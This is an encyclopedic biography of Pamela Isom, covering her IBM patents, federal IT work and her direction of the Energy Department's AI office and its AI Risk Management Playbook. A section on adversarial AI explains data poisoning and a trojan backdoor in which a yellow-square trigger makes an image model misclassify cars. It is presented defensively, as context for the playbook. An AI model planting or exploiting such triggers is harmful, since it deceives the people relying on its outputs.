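# Pamela Isom: a career in corporate technology, federal IT and AI governance

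## Programmer, IBM architect and cloud consultant, to 2014

Pamela K. Isom is an American technology executive who has worked in corporate computing, federal information technology (IT) and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Until 2014 she worked in private industry as a programmer, software architect and consultant, most visibly at IBM and Dell. From 2015 to 2018 she directed software development at the US Patent and Trademark Office. She then became a deputy chief information officer at the Department of Energy. In August 2021 the department's *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* announced her as head of its AI and Technology Office. Her staff there built the AI Risk Management Playbook, a searchable catalogue of AI risks with a suggested remedy for each. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that she stepped down on September 9, 2022. She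 later founded a firm, IsAdvice & Consulting.

At IBM she specialised in enterprise architecture, which means planning how an organisation's business processes, data, software and hardware fit together. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Enterprise Architecture Management Frameworks* gives its aim as aligning business strategy with technology strategy. If a bank wants customers to open accounts by phone, then before anyone writes code, its architects work out which databases, security checks and older programs the new service will affect. A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's IT as a whole. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how to build, buy and use AI. It has much in common with the older practice of governing IT projects, which Isom's early work was part of.

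### Education and first job

Isom earned her bachelor's degree at Chaminade University of Honolulu. In *Spotlight on Commerce* (2016), a Department of Commerce blog series, she recalled wanting to be a psychologist until a mentor talked her into programming classes. She decided on programming after the first class and worked as a computer science lab assistant to get more practice. Her degree, however, was in business administration, according to a biography Government Executive published while she was at the Energy Department. In *Women @ Energy* (2019), a U.S. Department of Energy interview, she remembered being the only African American woman in her computer classes and, early on, in many of her job assignments.

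After graduating, Isom became a programmer at a small firm that wrote software for municipalities. She called it her first real professional job but did not name the firm or give the year. She later earned a master's degree in information systems management from Walden University. Her official biography as AI office director, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Pamela Isom*, lists only those two degrees.

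### EDS, IBM and Dell

Isom, her employers and her publishers wrote most of the published accounts of her corporate years, and the dates in them are imprecise. A later biography, the American Security Project's *Pamela K. Isom*, gives a single span, 1990 to 2014, for her work at Electronic Data Systems (EDS, an IT services company that Hewlett-Packard bought in 2008), IBM and Dell. It says she held senior leadership roles throughout that period and worked for clients in banking, finance, telecommunications, manufacturing and e-commerce. That probably overstates her seniority in the early years, since Government Executive lists "Software Engineer" among her private-sector titles, along with "Executive Enterprise Architect" and "Principal Executive Consultant". None of these accounts gives a title or separate dates for her time at EDS.

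Her time at IBM is better documented, because patents carry filing dates. She was the inventor on a patent application filed on August 29, 2007 and assigned to IBM, so she was almost certainly working there by then. By the time she wrote her book on cloud computing, she was an executive architect in IBM Global Business Services, the company's consulting arm. O'Reilly's *About the Authors* adds that she led clients' cloud projects and belonged to the IBM Academy of Technology, a company body of technical staff, where she ran initiatives on "smarter cities" and on cloud computing in heavily regulated settings. She also managed a patent board in her part of the business, according to her Cisco Press biography.

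The book came out in June 2012 with her IBM title on it. By August 23, when the trade site Data Center Knowledge reviewed it, she had moved to Dell as a global principal consultant. There she led large consulting projects on cloud strategy and new data centres. The American Security Project's dates for her private-sector career end in 2014, and she joined the Patent Office the following year.

Before she moved to government, Isom twice received a Black Engineer of the Year Award in the Modern Day Technology Leaders category, according to her Cisco Press biography, which does not give the years. The biography also lists her as a key contributor to three books: John Lamb's *The Greening of IT*, a question-and-answer book on software services by Kerrie Holley and Ali Arsanjani, and *Cloud Computing for Business* by The Open Group, an industry standards body whose editorial board she also sat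 on.

### Five patents

Patent Leaderboard's *Pamela K. Isom* lists five IBM patents granted between September 2011 and November 2014, the last three after she had left for Dell.

The earliest, *Ergonomics-based health facilitator for computer users* (Carroll, Dellafera and Isom, 2011), described a system that checks how a person sits at a desk and suggests corrections. A digital camera photographs the user, and software uses trigonometry to calculate distances and angles between the body, monitor, keyboard and desk. A locator bounces a radio or infrared signal off the mouse to check whether it is on its tray. If the user reports a headache or eye strain by typing it in, the screen displays test words on a shaded background, which a person with strained eyes would struggle to read.

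The program then compares its measurements with a set of ergonomic rules. For example, if a user reports tingling legs and the photograph shows only the toes touching the floor, the program recommends a footrest, because one rule requires the feet to be level with the floor. If the user's stored history includes a cast on the right leg, which must stay raised, the program instead suggests a change of position that helps the left leg. The recommendation also depends on the software in use, because posture matters less to someone watching a film than to someone drafting in a design program. The screen shows one figure in the user's current posture and another in the ideal posture. After two hours on one project the system may suggest a break, and it can switch off the mouse's scroll wheel for a while if the user overuses it.

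The system uses no machine learning; people write its rules in advance. Carroll and colleagues recognized that it would gather sensitive information, including age, weight and medical history. They warned that an employer could use such a history either to accommodate a worker with special needs or to discriminate against one, and they wanted it kept confidential and used only with the worker's permission. But none of the patent's twenty claims, which define the legal right, requires confidentiality or permission. The patent also describes no trial with office workers.

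The second patent bears more directly on her later career. *Governance framework for architecture design in a service oriented enterprise* (Isom, 2012), which lists her as sole inventor, sets out a method for companies moving to service-oriented architecture (SOA), a way of building software from reusable services. For instance, a retailer's website and call centre might both use the same service to check payments. Isom's premise was that moving from existing systems to SOA is full of problems, and that a reusable framework would help a project team through them.

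The team starts with a generic framework and divides it into two domains. The governance domain holds principles and policies: the new system's goals, people's responsibilities, and the laws it must satisfy, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting. Isom described this domain as a general "way of thinking". The architecture domain holds the specific elements and requirements. It is far more detailed, so the team divides it again, preferably into nine sub-domains.

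| Sub-domain | Subject | Example of an activity |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Principles and policies for the other eight | Determining how ready the organisation is for SOA |
| Presentation | Devices and screens through which users see data | Defining usability requirements |
| Business | Business processes and their rules | Identifying candidate business services |
| Application | Particular software applications | Selecting tools and packages |
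| Information | Making data meaningful to the people who use it | Defining access to business intelligence |
| Data | Format, storage and management of data | Writing data governance and access guidelines |
| Integration | Communication between services | Designing a shared messaging layer |
| Security | Safe supply and use of services | Defining user roles |
| System | Hardware, software and performance standards | Creating performance plans |

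Next the team lists the activities that each part of the framework requires. It describes each one in three respects: what the activity will accomplish for the business, why the business outcome depends on it, and what measure will track progress. Every activity also gets an owner and a status marker. (In the sample chart for a "Project X", one of the owners is Pam.)

The team considers the particular client only at this point. A large organisation usually already has a system development life cycle, a set procedure with standard documents for taking software from plan to release. The team maps the activities, owners and status markers onto those documents and fills any gaps. A computer creates the new architecture from the result, and the team sets deployment dates for both domains and draws up a project plan.

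Much of this is project management described in patent language. The first claim expressly assigns only one step to a processor, the creation of the architecture from the mapped descriptions. Isom wrote that the framework assures a customer of an architecture that will function properly, but she supports this with sample charts, not results from clients. A more modest benefit is easier to believe, that the mapping should reveal whether a client's procedure lacks a security review or an owner before the project is under way.

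Isom was also the sole inventor on the other three patents. Two share the title *Modifying an information technology architecture framework*, and the third, its title shortened here, is *Implementing an optimal intelligent enterprise architecture*. The earlier of the pair, Isom (2013), describes a method for repairing a company's system. A computer analysis finds the "pain points" that make the system slow or risky, and engineers test replacement components in a simulation. They install the real components only if the simulated ones fix the problem and cause no new ones. In the paper *Intelligent Enterprise Architecture*, the title term refers to an approach with four entry points: cloud, social computing, environmental concerns and information.

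### *Is Your Company Ready for Cloud*

Cloud computing, the renting of computing power, storage or software over a network, raised a new version of the governance problem because someone else now owned part of a company's system. *Is Your Company Ready for Cloud* (Isom and Holley, 2012) was written for senior executives deciding whether and how to adopt the cloud. Isom's co-author, Kerrie Holley, was an IBM Fellow and a chief technology officer in the same consulting arm.

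They generally advise companies to treat the cloud as part of the enterprise architecture, not as a separate purchase, and to accept that it will not suit every application. An adoption strategy should meet ten expectations, including a stated vision, specific uses, a projected return on investment, metrics and defined governance. A company chooses what to move by using a decision model with top-down and bottom-up analyses. Later, it runs pilot programmes and plans how to retire old applications. They also offer guidance for companies that start without an enterprise architecture.

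The governance chapter builds a framework from five components: principles and policies, organisational structure, financials, processes, and metrics and tools. The patent Isom filed in 2007 also began with principles and policies and required owners and measures. The chapter differs from the patent more in its attention to outside companies, with separate treatment of governance when a company has outsourced its IT and governance of cloud service brokers, the intermediaries between a company and its cloud providers. Isom and Holley also discussed how to govern innovation. The publisher's summary of the chapter, O'Reilly's *What About Governance?*, lists being able to explain the business value of governance to others as a main outcome for readers, which suggests that Isom and Holley expected some resistance.

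*Mitigating Risk*, as previewed by O'Reilly, begins by defining risk as the impact of an event "factored with its probability of occurrence", where the impact may be good or bad. If "factored with" means multiplied by, a 2% chance of an outage that costs $100,000 is the same risk as a 20% chance of one that costs $10,000. This rule works for routine losses, but less well for rare ones that could ruin a company. The chapter's first worked case is a small online retailer that rents infrastructure during an eventful time of year.

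The chapter then goes through questions an executive might ask: how to pick providers that fit the company's strategy, what to do if the company lacks the knowledge to choose well, and what to do if the people affected reject the change. Isom and Holley then discuss the balance between privacy and transparency, the management of agreed service levels, performance, and the complications of operating in several countries. Most of these risks concern the company's own competence, staff and contracts, and few are technical faults.

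The endorsement on the publisher's page is weak evidence of the book's reception, because it came from Sue Miller-Sylvia, the IBM vice president in charge of Application Innovation Services, where Isom had worked. Bill Kleyman, a cloud architect who contributed to Data Center Knowledge, gave a more independent view in *Book Review* (Kleyman, 2012). He thought the opening chapter was among the best introductions he had seen in a while and found the material on management and governance very well laid out. He praised the risk chapter for looking for the root causes of risk, beginning with whether the cloud suits the company's strategy at all. He also considered the discussion "very agnostic", even though the book had two IBM authors and was published by IBM Press. Kleyman recommended the book highly and found no fault with it, so his review is better evidence that a practitioner found it useful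 than that anyone had tested its advice. The book is now out of print.

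## Federal IT posts at the Patent Office and the Energy Department, 2015 to 2021

### Software at the Patent Office

Isom joined the Patent Office in 2015 as director of its Office of Application Engineering and Development, which built the agency's patent, trademark and corporate software. According to USPTO's 2012 web page *Office of the Chief Information Officer*, the office managed these systems through their full life cycle. Its engineers designed and wrote each system, checked that it met the requirements of the staff who would use it, and handed it to a separate operations office for final testing and release. The office had five divisions: one each for patent, trademark and corporate systems, one for software architecture and engineering, and one for functional testing.

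Other parts of the CIO's organisation shared the work, so late or failed software could be the fault of any of several offices. One office dealt with the patent and trademark departments as customers, planned the projects and managed the budgets. The operations office ran the data centres and servers. All of them came under a deputy CIO, who came under the CIO. John Owens was CIO when USPTO described the same arrangement in January 2017.

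In her March 2016 blog post, Isom wrote that the Patent Office had long ago adopted agile development, in which programmers build software in short rounds and correct mistakes early by showing users the result of each round. Her engineers were "no longer isolated from customers", she wrote, and they designed systems around the people who would use them. The agency also held public events where engineers from companies and other agencies shared techniques. Isom said she was drawn to the Patent Office because women held leadership positions at every level, many of them in technical work. She also praised its flexible schedules, telework and mentoring. The post was part of a series promoting the Commerce Department's staff, so it is better evidence of her aims for the office than of its performance.

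### Replacing the examination systems

During Isom's tenure, the Patent Office was replacing the old software its examiners used to judge patent and trademark applications. The patent and trademark programmes both began before she arrived and continued after she left.

The patent programme, Patent End-to-End, started in fiscal year 2011. (A federal fiscal year begins the previous October.) In the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Its Cost Estimating, Scheduling, and Agile Practices* (2022), auditors divided its costs and results into three phases:

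| Phase | Planned years | Actual years | Planned cost | Actual cost | New systems planned | Systems developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2011–2013 | 2011–2015 | $130.2 million | $159.8 million | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 2015–2017 | 2015–2019 | $337.5 million | $344.8 million | 7 | 2 |
| Third | 2017–2021 | 2017–2020 | $371.9 million | $229.4 million | 6 | 1 |

The programme had nine separate systems, of which the agency developed three, cancelled one and deferred five. The systems planned for each phase add up to more than nine because the agency carried unfinished systems from one phase into the next.

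The auditors' summary compares the first budget of $130.2 million with total spending of $734 million. This makes the overspending look worse than it was, because the later phases had their own budgets. Delivery was a bigger problem than overspending. The second phase, which covers most of Isom's time at the agency, cost only about 2% more than planned, but it took two extra years and produced two of its seven systems. The third phase came in $142.5 million under budget, but five systems were still unbuilt, so this wasn't really a saving.

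The law firm Harness IP (2019) reported that in December 2016 the Patent Office first piloted Office Correspondence, a tool for writing examiners' official letters to applicants. By the end of 2018, more than half of the patent examiners were using it.

In August 2018, the month after the Energy Department selected Isom for her next post, the system that tracks every step of a patent application went offline for nine days. The auditors said this happened partly because the Patent Office had postponed replacing or upgrading its older systems, but they did not say who made that decision.

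The trademark programme had a larger overrun. In 2011 the agency expected to spend $30.3 million and finish in fiscal year 2014. By July 2017 it expected to spend $260.7 million and finish in 2021, according to an earlier audit from the same inspector general, *USPTO Needs to Improve Management over the Implementation* (2019). The agency also had to spend about $38.6 million from 2011 to 2017 to keep the old trademark systems running.

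The audit describes one failure in detail. In May 2016, two months after Isom's blog post, the agency hired a group of trademark attorneys, known as Law Office 122, and trained them on a new examination tool. The attorneys could not use it to examine international filings, send final decisions or draft appeal briefs, so the law office stopped using it and retrained on the old tool. The team in charge of the investment then reported to a review board, as an accomplishment, that the attorneys had processed 5,296 official letters with the new tool, but did not mention that they had stopped using it.

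The auditors found failures in the close work with users that Isom had described. The CIO's office had skipped user acceptance testing, in which the intended users try the software before its release. The agency had also relied on contractors to translate the attorneys' needs into instructions for programmers. The contractors did not know the trademark business and left so often that staff were constantly training new ones.

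Isom's office probably had a part in this, since it included divisions for trademark systems and functional testing. But the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General criticised the CIO's office as a whole, the investment team and the review boards. The first phase of the trademark programme had also ended in fiscal year 2015, about when Isom arrived, at a cost of $68 million, more than double the original estimate. The evidence does not show whether she contributed to the later problems, tried to prevent them or helped fix them. The fixes included hiring agency staff to replace the contractors, agreeing to test earlier and setting up a joint team with the trademark department.

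The problems with user feedback also continued after she left. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General looked at the new patent search tool in the first half of 2021 and judged that support staff had closed 419 user requests, 57% of those it evaluated, without sufficiently resolving them.

### The IT service broker

Isom was next the Energy Department's deputy CIO for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation, from July 2018 until the spring of 2021. According to a biography published by Government Executive, she advanced the CIO office's move towards becoming an "IT service broker".

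The Department of Energy's *Information Resources Management Strategy* (2019) contrasts an IT broker with an IT owner. An owner buys and runs its own systems, spends first on maintaining them, and judges itself against a list of requirements that may be out of date. A broker starts from what users need to do and arranges for someone, often an outside cloud company, to provide a suitable service. It regularly checks whether the service is still useful and changes it if not.

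For example, the department was replacing its on-premises email systems with a government version of Microsoft's Office 365. It would then need fewer support staff, and could add accounts if the workforce grew without investing heavily in new equipment. It had also set up cloud environments with Amazon and Microsoft and was moving applications there from ageing data centres in Germantown and Albuquerque, which it hoped to empty eventually. In November 2018 it awarded a purchasing agreement for cybersecurity, telecommunications and other IT support, and described this as the start of its change from owner to broker.

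The strategy is one-sided, since it lists only the faults of owners and only the merits of brokers. A broker still depends on its suppliers, and much of Isom and Holley's book was about choosing suppliers and holding them to agreed service levels. The strategy does call for service level agreements. It also claims that the email move saved money but does not give the amount.

As part of the change, the department planned to retrain staff who had maintained servers to manage contracts and services. In her 2019 interview with the U.S. Department of Energy, Isom called the transition a significant cultural shift and said that part of it was helping employees understand how they contributed to the department's mission. She also spoke on a cloud panel at a summit presented by Dell, her former employer. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, reported that agency IT leaders welcomed the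 federal "Cloud Smart" policy because it encouraged agencies to move to the cloud strategically rather than buy it for its own sake. Isom and Holley had given companies similar advice in 2012.

### Data and maps

For part of this period Isom was also the department's chief data officer, the official who sets the rules for sharing and managing its data, but the dates are uncertain. The department had created the post by April 23, 2019, when it issued the IT strategy. Isom held the post by May 15, when the department interviewed her under that title and she used it in her answers. The author's note to an article she published late that year lists her only as deputy CIO, and the undated Government Executive biography describes her as an adviser to chief data officers. She had probably given up the post by the end of the year, although a missing title is weak evidence. In the interview she named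 AI governance first among the things that excited her about the job.

Isom was also the department's senior official for geospatial information, meaning data tied to places, such as the route of a power line. In Carahsoft's *Teaming Up on Emerging Technologies* (2021), she said her team was building a "dynamic data fabric", a layer of software that would let analysts combine the department's separate collections of geospatial data and use the results in machine learning. She also led thinking for the Innovation Community Center, which the department set up in 2019 to develop and test new technology.

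She considered scale the biggest challenge, because her platforms had to serve the whole department, including the national laboratories. She added that customers sometimes did not understand a new tool or what it could do for them, so each project also had to prepare the organisation to use it. The interview was sponsored content and took place before the data fabric was finished, so it covers her plans more than her results.

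Isom won a 2021 Federal 100 Award and two Gears of Government Awards for her work on AI and geospatial data science, according to her official Department of Energy biography. While she was at the Patent Office, the Department of Commerce had honoured her in the National Inventors Hall of Fame's Women of Innovation exhibition.

### An article on cyberthreats to the power grid

Isom's biographies cite a peer-reviewed paper, "IT Modernization in the Energy Sector to Mitigate Cyber Threats of our Critical Infrastructure", which the journal *Cyber Security* published under a slightly different title. In *IT modernisation in the energy sector*, Isom (2019) argued that utilities were giving attackers more ways in by connecting more of their equipment to the internet to manage supply and demand. She cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged industrial equipment while operators' screens showed normal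 readings.

Her main illustration was a blackout in New York City on July 13, 2019, which cut power to about 72,000 customers for roughly five hours. The utility blamed a transmission disturbance, not an attack, and Isom used the event as an analogy. She argued that a modern grid should continuously monitor its whole network, track which parts depend on which, and automatically isolate faults or route power around them, which would also limit the damage from an attack.

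She recommended three measures. The first was zero trust, a security method in which no user or device has standing permission to enter a network. When a company wants to monitor electricity meters, for example, an intermediary system checks its identity, its credentials and the policy that applies, then opens only the segment of the network that contains the meters. The permission expires, and the company has to prove its identity again. This makes it much harder for someone who steals the company's password to reach the controls of a substation.

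Isom supported this with forecasts from the research firm Gartner, including one that 60% of enterprises would replace most of their older remote-access networks with zero trust by 2023. But these forecasts cover only adoption and do not estimate how many attacks zero trust would stop.

Her second measure was better data. She wanted utilities to run simulations on live data and to organise data by subject instead of by the application that produced it, so that everyone would work from a consistent view. She also called for diverse teams to build the data sets and for AI tools to check both the data and the algorithms. In one of her examples, a model safely redirects power from a homeowner's battery to the neighbourhood while the owner is on holiday. In another, location data guides rescue crews to people stranded in a disaster, so operators must be able to detect tampering with that data.

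The third was enterprise architecture, the subject of four of her five patents. Isom described an unnamed executive who wanted to know which security tools were protecting the bulk power grid. An architectural model showed two tools that met some of the executive's needs. After comparing costs, business effects and returns, the executive chose a third tool as the standard. The exercise also revealed duplicated systems, a shortage of cyber risk specialists and a gap in the policy for rerouting power during a crisis.

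This last case is the most persuasive part of the article because it shows how an inventory can reveal problems that nobody was looking for, but Isom did not identify the organisation or report whether its security improved. Her design for protecting a grid is plausible, but the article includes no test of it. She listed useful measures, such as the average time to detect and respond to an incident, but gave no results for them.

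### The Frontier Development Lab

Isom's best-known research partnership began after she moved to the Energy Department's AI office. In 2022 the department joined the Frontier Development Lab, a programme that pairs machine-learning specialists with scientists for an intensive summer project. Its partners included NASA, the SETI Institute (a non-profit that studies the origins and prevalence of life in the universe), Google Cloud, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Nvidia. That year's programme offered eight weeks of paid research and started on June 20 at the institute's headquarters in California.

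The Department of Energy contributed seven challenges, including adapting the power grid to climate change, finding the areas most likely to catch fire from satellite images, and forecasting earthquakes at sites for storing carbon dioxide underground. In another, researchers were to look for a better balance between false alarms and missed threats in the detectors that search teams use to find illicit nuclear material in cities. Natural radiation varies from place to place and sets off many false alarms in sensitive detectors, but making them less sensitive could miss a real threat.

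Another challenge was to develop AI tools to help the department keep up with hydrogen research and identify the most promising ideas. The lab's work that year led to *H2-Golden-Retriever* (2022), a paper on a tool for making evidence-based decisions about hydrogen research grants. In the acknowledgements, the researchers credited two other Energy Department employees, Anne Marie Esposito and Marika Wieliczko, with conceiving and formulating the challenge.

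A biography from after Isom left government says she "established an inaugural research program" with NASA and these partners, which is true only of the Energy Department's part in it. The Frontier Development Lab was already running as an AI accelerator for NASA and the European Space Agency when *Learnings from Frontier Development Lab and SpaceML* (2020) appeared. In 2022 the SETI Institute's chief executive welcomed the department as a new federal partner, and Isom said she was honoured to co-sponsor the effort.

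The same biography credits her efforts with a 54% increase in diversity, including gender and ethnicity. It does not specify whose diversity rose, from what level or over what period. In a small programme the figure could mean very little, since an increase from 13 participants to 20 would be 54%. An increase is plausible because the lab planned to recruit through historically Black colleges, other minority-serving institutions and tribal colleges. But the department claimed in its announcement that the lab's teams had always been more diverse than the best in industry and academia, which makes it harder to know how much of any increase was due to Isom.

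## Directing the Energy Department's AI office, 2021 to 2022

### Origins and mandate

Secretary of Energy Rick Perry created the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) in September 2019, seven months after the president ordered federal agencies to keep investing in AI. *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (Department of Energy, 2019) calls the office a "coordinating hub" for the department's AI work. The office reported to the under secretary for science. Cheryl Ingstad, whom the department recruited from industry, became its first director in February 2020.

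The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2021) describes the department's AI investment as "largely uncoordinated". AI projects shared budgets with quantum computing and new supercomputers, and nobody had a complete list of the projects. In November 2019, AITO reported AI spending of $102.8 million in fiscal year 2019 and an estimated $161.9 million in 2020. These figures left out work that the national laboratories paid for from their own research funds or with outside partners. The office had identified almost 300 projects, which it estimated was about half the total. It then built a database called the AI Exchange to collect the rest, and two years later the laboratories were still checking and updating their entries.

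Isom moved from the CIO's office to become acting director of AITO in April 2021, and the department made her director that August. She ran AITO for about 17 months, until her last day on September 9, 2022. One later biography dates her directorship from 2018 to 2022, but those years cover her whole time at the department.

The Department of Energy's *FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021), which Isom signed, set five goals: trustworthy AI, a departmental AI strategy, an AI council, partnerships and staff training. It forecast that the department would be the government's lead agency in civilian use of AI by fiscal year 2023. AITO had that ambition before she arrived, and its newsletter had warned in late 2020 that data, models and algorithms needed protection. Isom changed the emphasis by adding advice on trustworthy AI to the office's mission statement, which on its website in January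 2021 was about speed, scale and American leadership.

She described the office's three teams in an April 2022 interview with The Business of Government, a magazine published by a research centre at IBM, her former employer. One team handled leadership and administration. The second, the portfolio team, reviewed the department's AI investments, looked for gaps and produced tools for reducing risk. The third, the strategy and partnerships team, worked on the departmental AI strategy and dealt with outside organisations.

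### How the playbook worked

The AI Risk Management Playbook was typical of the portfolio team's work. Users could search its risks and remedies by keyword or filter them by project stage, type of risk, asset at stake, their own role or principle of trustworthy AI. An engineer about to buy a data set, for instance, could see only the risks of acquiring data. Isom gave the example of a team that wanted 90% accuracy and got 80%. "Something is wrong there," she said (Desmond, 2021, *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI*). The playbook was meant to help such a team work out what had gone wrong and what to consider in a new design.

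The stages follow an AI system from its hardware to its daily use. AITO's slides, the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness*, attach questions to each one:

| Stage | Task | Examples of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Secure the hardware and software | Who produced the processors? Where was the firmware made? |
| Data acquisition | Establish a chain of custody for the data | Who compiled and labelled it? Was it purchased? |
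| Model development | Secure training and testing | Who trained the model? Where did the test data come from? |
| Model deployment | Install the system securely | Is anyone watching it for anomalies? |
| Model performance | Monitor the output | Is it accurate, reliable and unbiased? Who has access? |

The playbook resembles the governance framework Isom patented at IBM, but that framework assigned an owner to every activity, while project teams could ignore the playbook's advice.

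Its other foundation was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order set nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI outside national security. Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook* counts 138 risks in the playbook and sorts them by principle:

| Principle | What the order asks, in brief | Risks |
|---|---|---|
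| Accurate, reliable and effective | Use AI only for the kinds of task it was trained for | 46 |
| Safe, secure and resilient | Withstand faults and deliberate manipulation | 25 |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Obey the law, including on privacy and civil rights | 15 |
| Accountable | Make the agency answerable for its safeguards | 14 |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | Use AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks | 11 |
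| Regularly monitored | Keep testing, and be able to switch the system off | 8 |
| Responsible and traceable | Document the design, data and human roles | 8 |
| Understandable | Let experts and users follow how results arise | 6 |
| Transparent | Disclose relevant information to Congress and the public | 5 |

Accuracy and security together account for 71 of the 138 entries, just over half. Stanford's commentary treats this as a guide to how the department thinks about AI risk, but cautions that the shorter lists may be no less important. The counts depend on how finely the staff divided each subject, and ten entries about faulty sensors could be less serious than one about a model that nobody can switch off. Still, the spread suggests that AITO approached AI mainly as an engineering and security problem, as one might expect in a department responsible for nuclear weapons and the power grid.

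### Adversarial AI and the "airplane" slide

Many of the security risks come under what the department called adversarial AI, meaning malicious techniques that deceive a machine-learning model, degrade it, or invert it by working backwards from its outputs to the data it learned from. AITO's slides distinguish these techniques, which exploit the way algorithms learn, from conventional cyberattacks, which exploit mistakes in code. Even a program without bugs can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

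The office's standard example was data poisoning. A slide in the Department of Energy's *Trustworthy AI & UAS Technology* (2022), a presentation on drones, shows a program that learns to recognise aeroplanes, cars and bicycles from labelled pictures. An attacker adds pictures falsely labelled "airplane". The learning algorithm finds features that pictures with the same label share, but it can't check whether the label is true. If some of the pictures labelled "airplane" show cars, wheels and windscreens become evidence of an aeroplane. The trained model then labels other objects "airplane", although the attacker never touched its code.

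Large-scale mislabelling tends to show up in testing, because the model makes obvious mistakes. The slides also describe a subtler form, the backdoor or "trojan". An attacker might add a small yellow square to 50 pictures of cars in a set of 10,000 and label those 50 "airplane". The square appears nowhere else, so the model can learn that a yellow square means an aeroplane. It still recognises ordinary cars, so a test on ordinary pictures finds nothing wrong. The attacker can then hide a real car from the system by putting a yellow square on it.

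This is why the playbook's second stage includes asking who compiled and labelled the data. Developers often buy data sets or download them free, and a chain of custody narrows down who could have tampered with them. It doesn't prove that the data is clean, and it doesn't help against attacks on a finished model. In experiments with such attacks, researchers put tape on a stop sign so that a vehicle's software classified it as a green light, and 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. AITO's slides give no figures for attacks on the department's own systems.

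Later guidance supports the office's account of the danger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in advice issued with American agencies, warned that someone who can manipulate a model's training data can also manipulate its logic. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, later published its own catalogue of attacks on AI. Elham Tabassi, the agency's chief AI adviser, said the catalogue was clear about the limitations of many defences, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*. So although the playbook recommended a remedy for every risk, some of those remedies could only have reduced the danger.

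### From internal tool to public release

The 2021 programme plan lists the playbook as an accomplishment only a few months after Isom took over, so her staff may have started it before she arrived. In October 2021 only department employees had access to it. Isom described it at an online conference that month, and MeriTalk, covering the talk, wrote that the department was working with the White House on a version for other agencies. In March 2022 she said she expected to release it in fiscal year 2023 and that NIST would incorporate parts of it into its own work.

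The department published the playbook on August 15, 2022, before that fiscal year had begun. Isom said that it should complement "existing playbooks and frameworks and not replace them" (Cooper, 2022, *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development*). She planned to hold town halls to gather comments and to put out another release with more functions.

Three days later NIST released the second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind, along with a separate playbook of suggested actions. The final framework followed in January 2023, only five months after the Energy Department had published a usable catalogue. Isom left less than four weeks after the catalogue's release, and the department had not named a successor when it confirmed her departure.

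### Isom's views in office

Isom's most frequent advice was to keep monitoring a model after putting it to use. She told a webinar in March 2022 that attackers could distort a deployed model from its original purpose and "we may not even know". Monitoring is also necessary when nobody attacks. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand from old data will probably get worse as more households buy electric cars. The playbook lists only eight risks under "regularly monitored", but this understates the importance of monitoring, which is also one of the playbook's five stages. The 2025 guidance from the Australian and American agencies also runs from planning to operation and monitoring. This shows that specialists agreed with her, but not how many failures monitoring catches.

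At the October 2021 conference she also said that "we do not use AI enough" in cybersecurity, whereas adversaries did, MeriTalk reported. She argued that software can look for suspicious activity continuously, work faster than human teams and notice things they miss. Isom gave no figures for adversaries' use of AI, but the evidence supports her about her own department. A month later the inspector general listed defence against cyberthreats among the department's opportunities to use AI. In December 2024 the auditors recommended that the department's intelligence office begin implementing AI, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*.

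This view is in some tension with her warnings about adversarial AI, since attackers can poison or deceive any model used to defend a network. Isom acknowledged the problem in her March 2022 talk, saying that using AI to defend critical infrastructure could itself make the infrastructure vulnerable. She proposed using more AI and monitoring it closely, which is reasonable if an agency has the staff. She told The Business of Government that she would like to see more talent in the department, particularly in responsible and trustworthy AI.

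Isom put more faith in people to prevent bias. She told The Business of Government that AI can separate right from wrong only by using data that people have labelled "right" and "wrong", so its standards are those of its developers and their data. She therefore wanted a diverse group of people either to check a model's results or to take part from the start. She called this one of the best ways to prevent bias, but cited no study. Her argument is strongest for omissions, because someone from a rural area may notice that a data set on power cuts covers only cities. It is weaker for small differences in error rates between groups, which reviewers can't see by looking at one result at a time. Measuring errors separately for each group would catch more of these differences. People also tend to defer to a computer's recommendation. Isom did warn that an agency could have "tons and tons of data"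 that still wasn't representative.

Isom was also concerned with who should test AI systems. By April 2022 AITO had convened a Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force, with members from across the department, to study how to establish teams for independent verification and validation. In this process, people outside the development team test whether a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Isom also wanted tools to audit and certify AI systems. The Patent Office's trademark software shows why outside checks matter, since the team in charge had reported a tool as a success after its users had given up on it.

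It is unclear what the task force produced. More than three years later, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) still relied heavily on self-reporting to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, which require extra safeguards. Officials would then work with the system's owner to confirm that the safeguards were in place. If the owner could not apply them, the chief AI officer would decide whether to grant a waiver or possibly end the use. This process lets someone outside the project stop it, but it is not the independent testing Isom had in mind.

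### The AI Advancement Council

Deputy Secretary David Turk approved the charter of the AI Advancement Council in April 2022. OpenGov Asia, which covered the launch, listed five members:

- the under secretary for science and innovation, as co-chair
- the under secretary for nuclear security, as co-chair
- the director of AITO, as executive secretariat
- the general counsel
- the director of the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence

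The council was to coordinate the department's AI activities, set its priorities and oversee governance, innovation and ethics. It would also advise AITO on strategy and how to carry it out.

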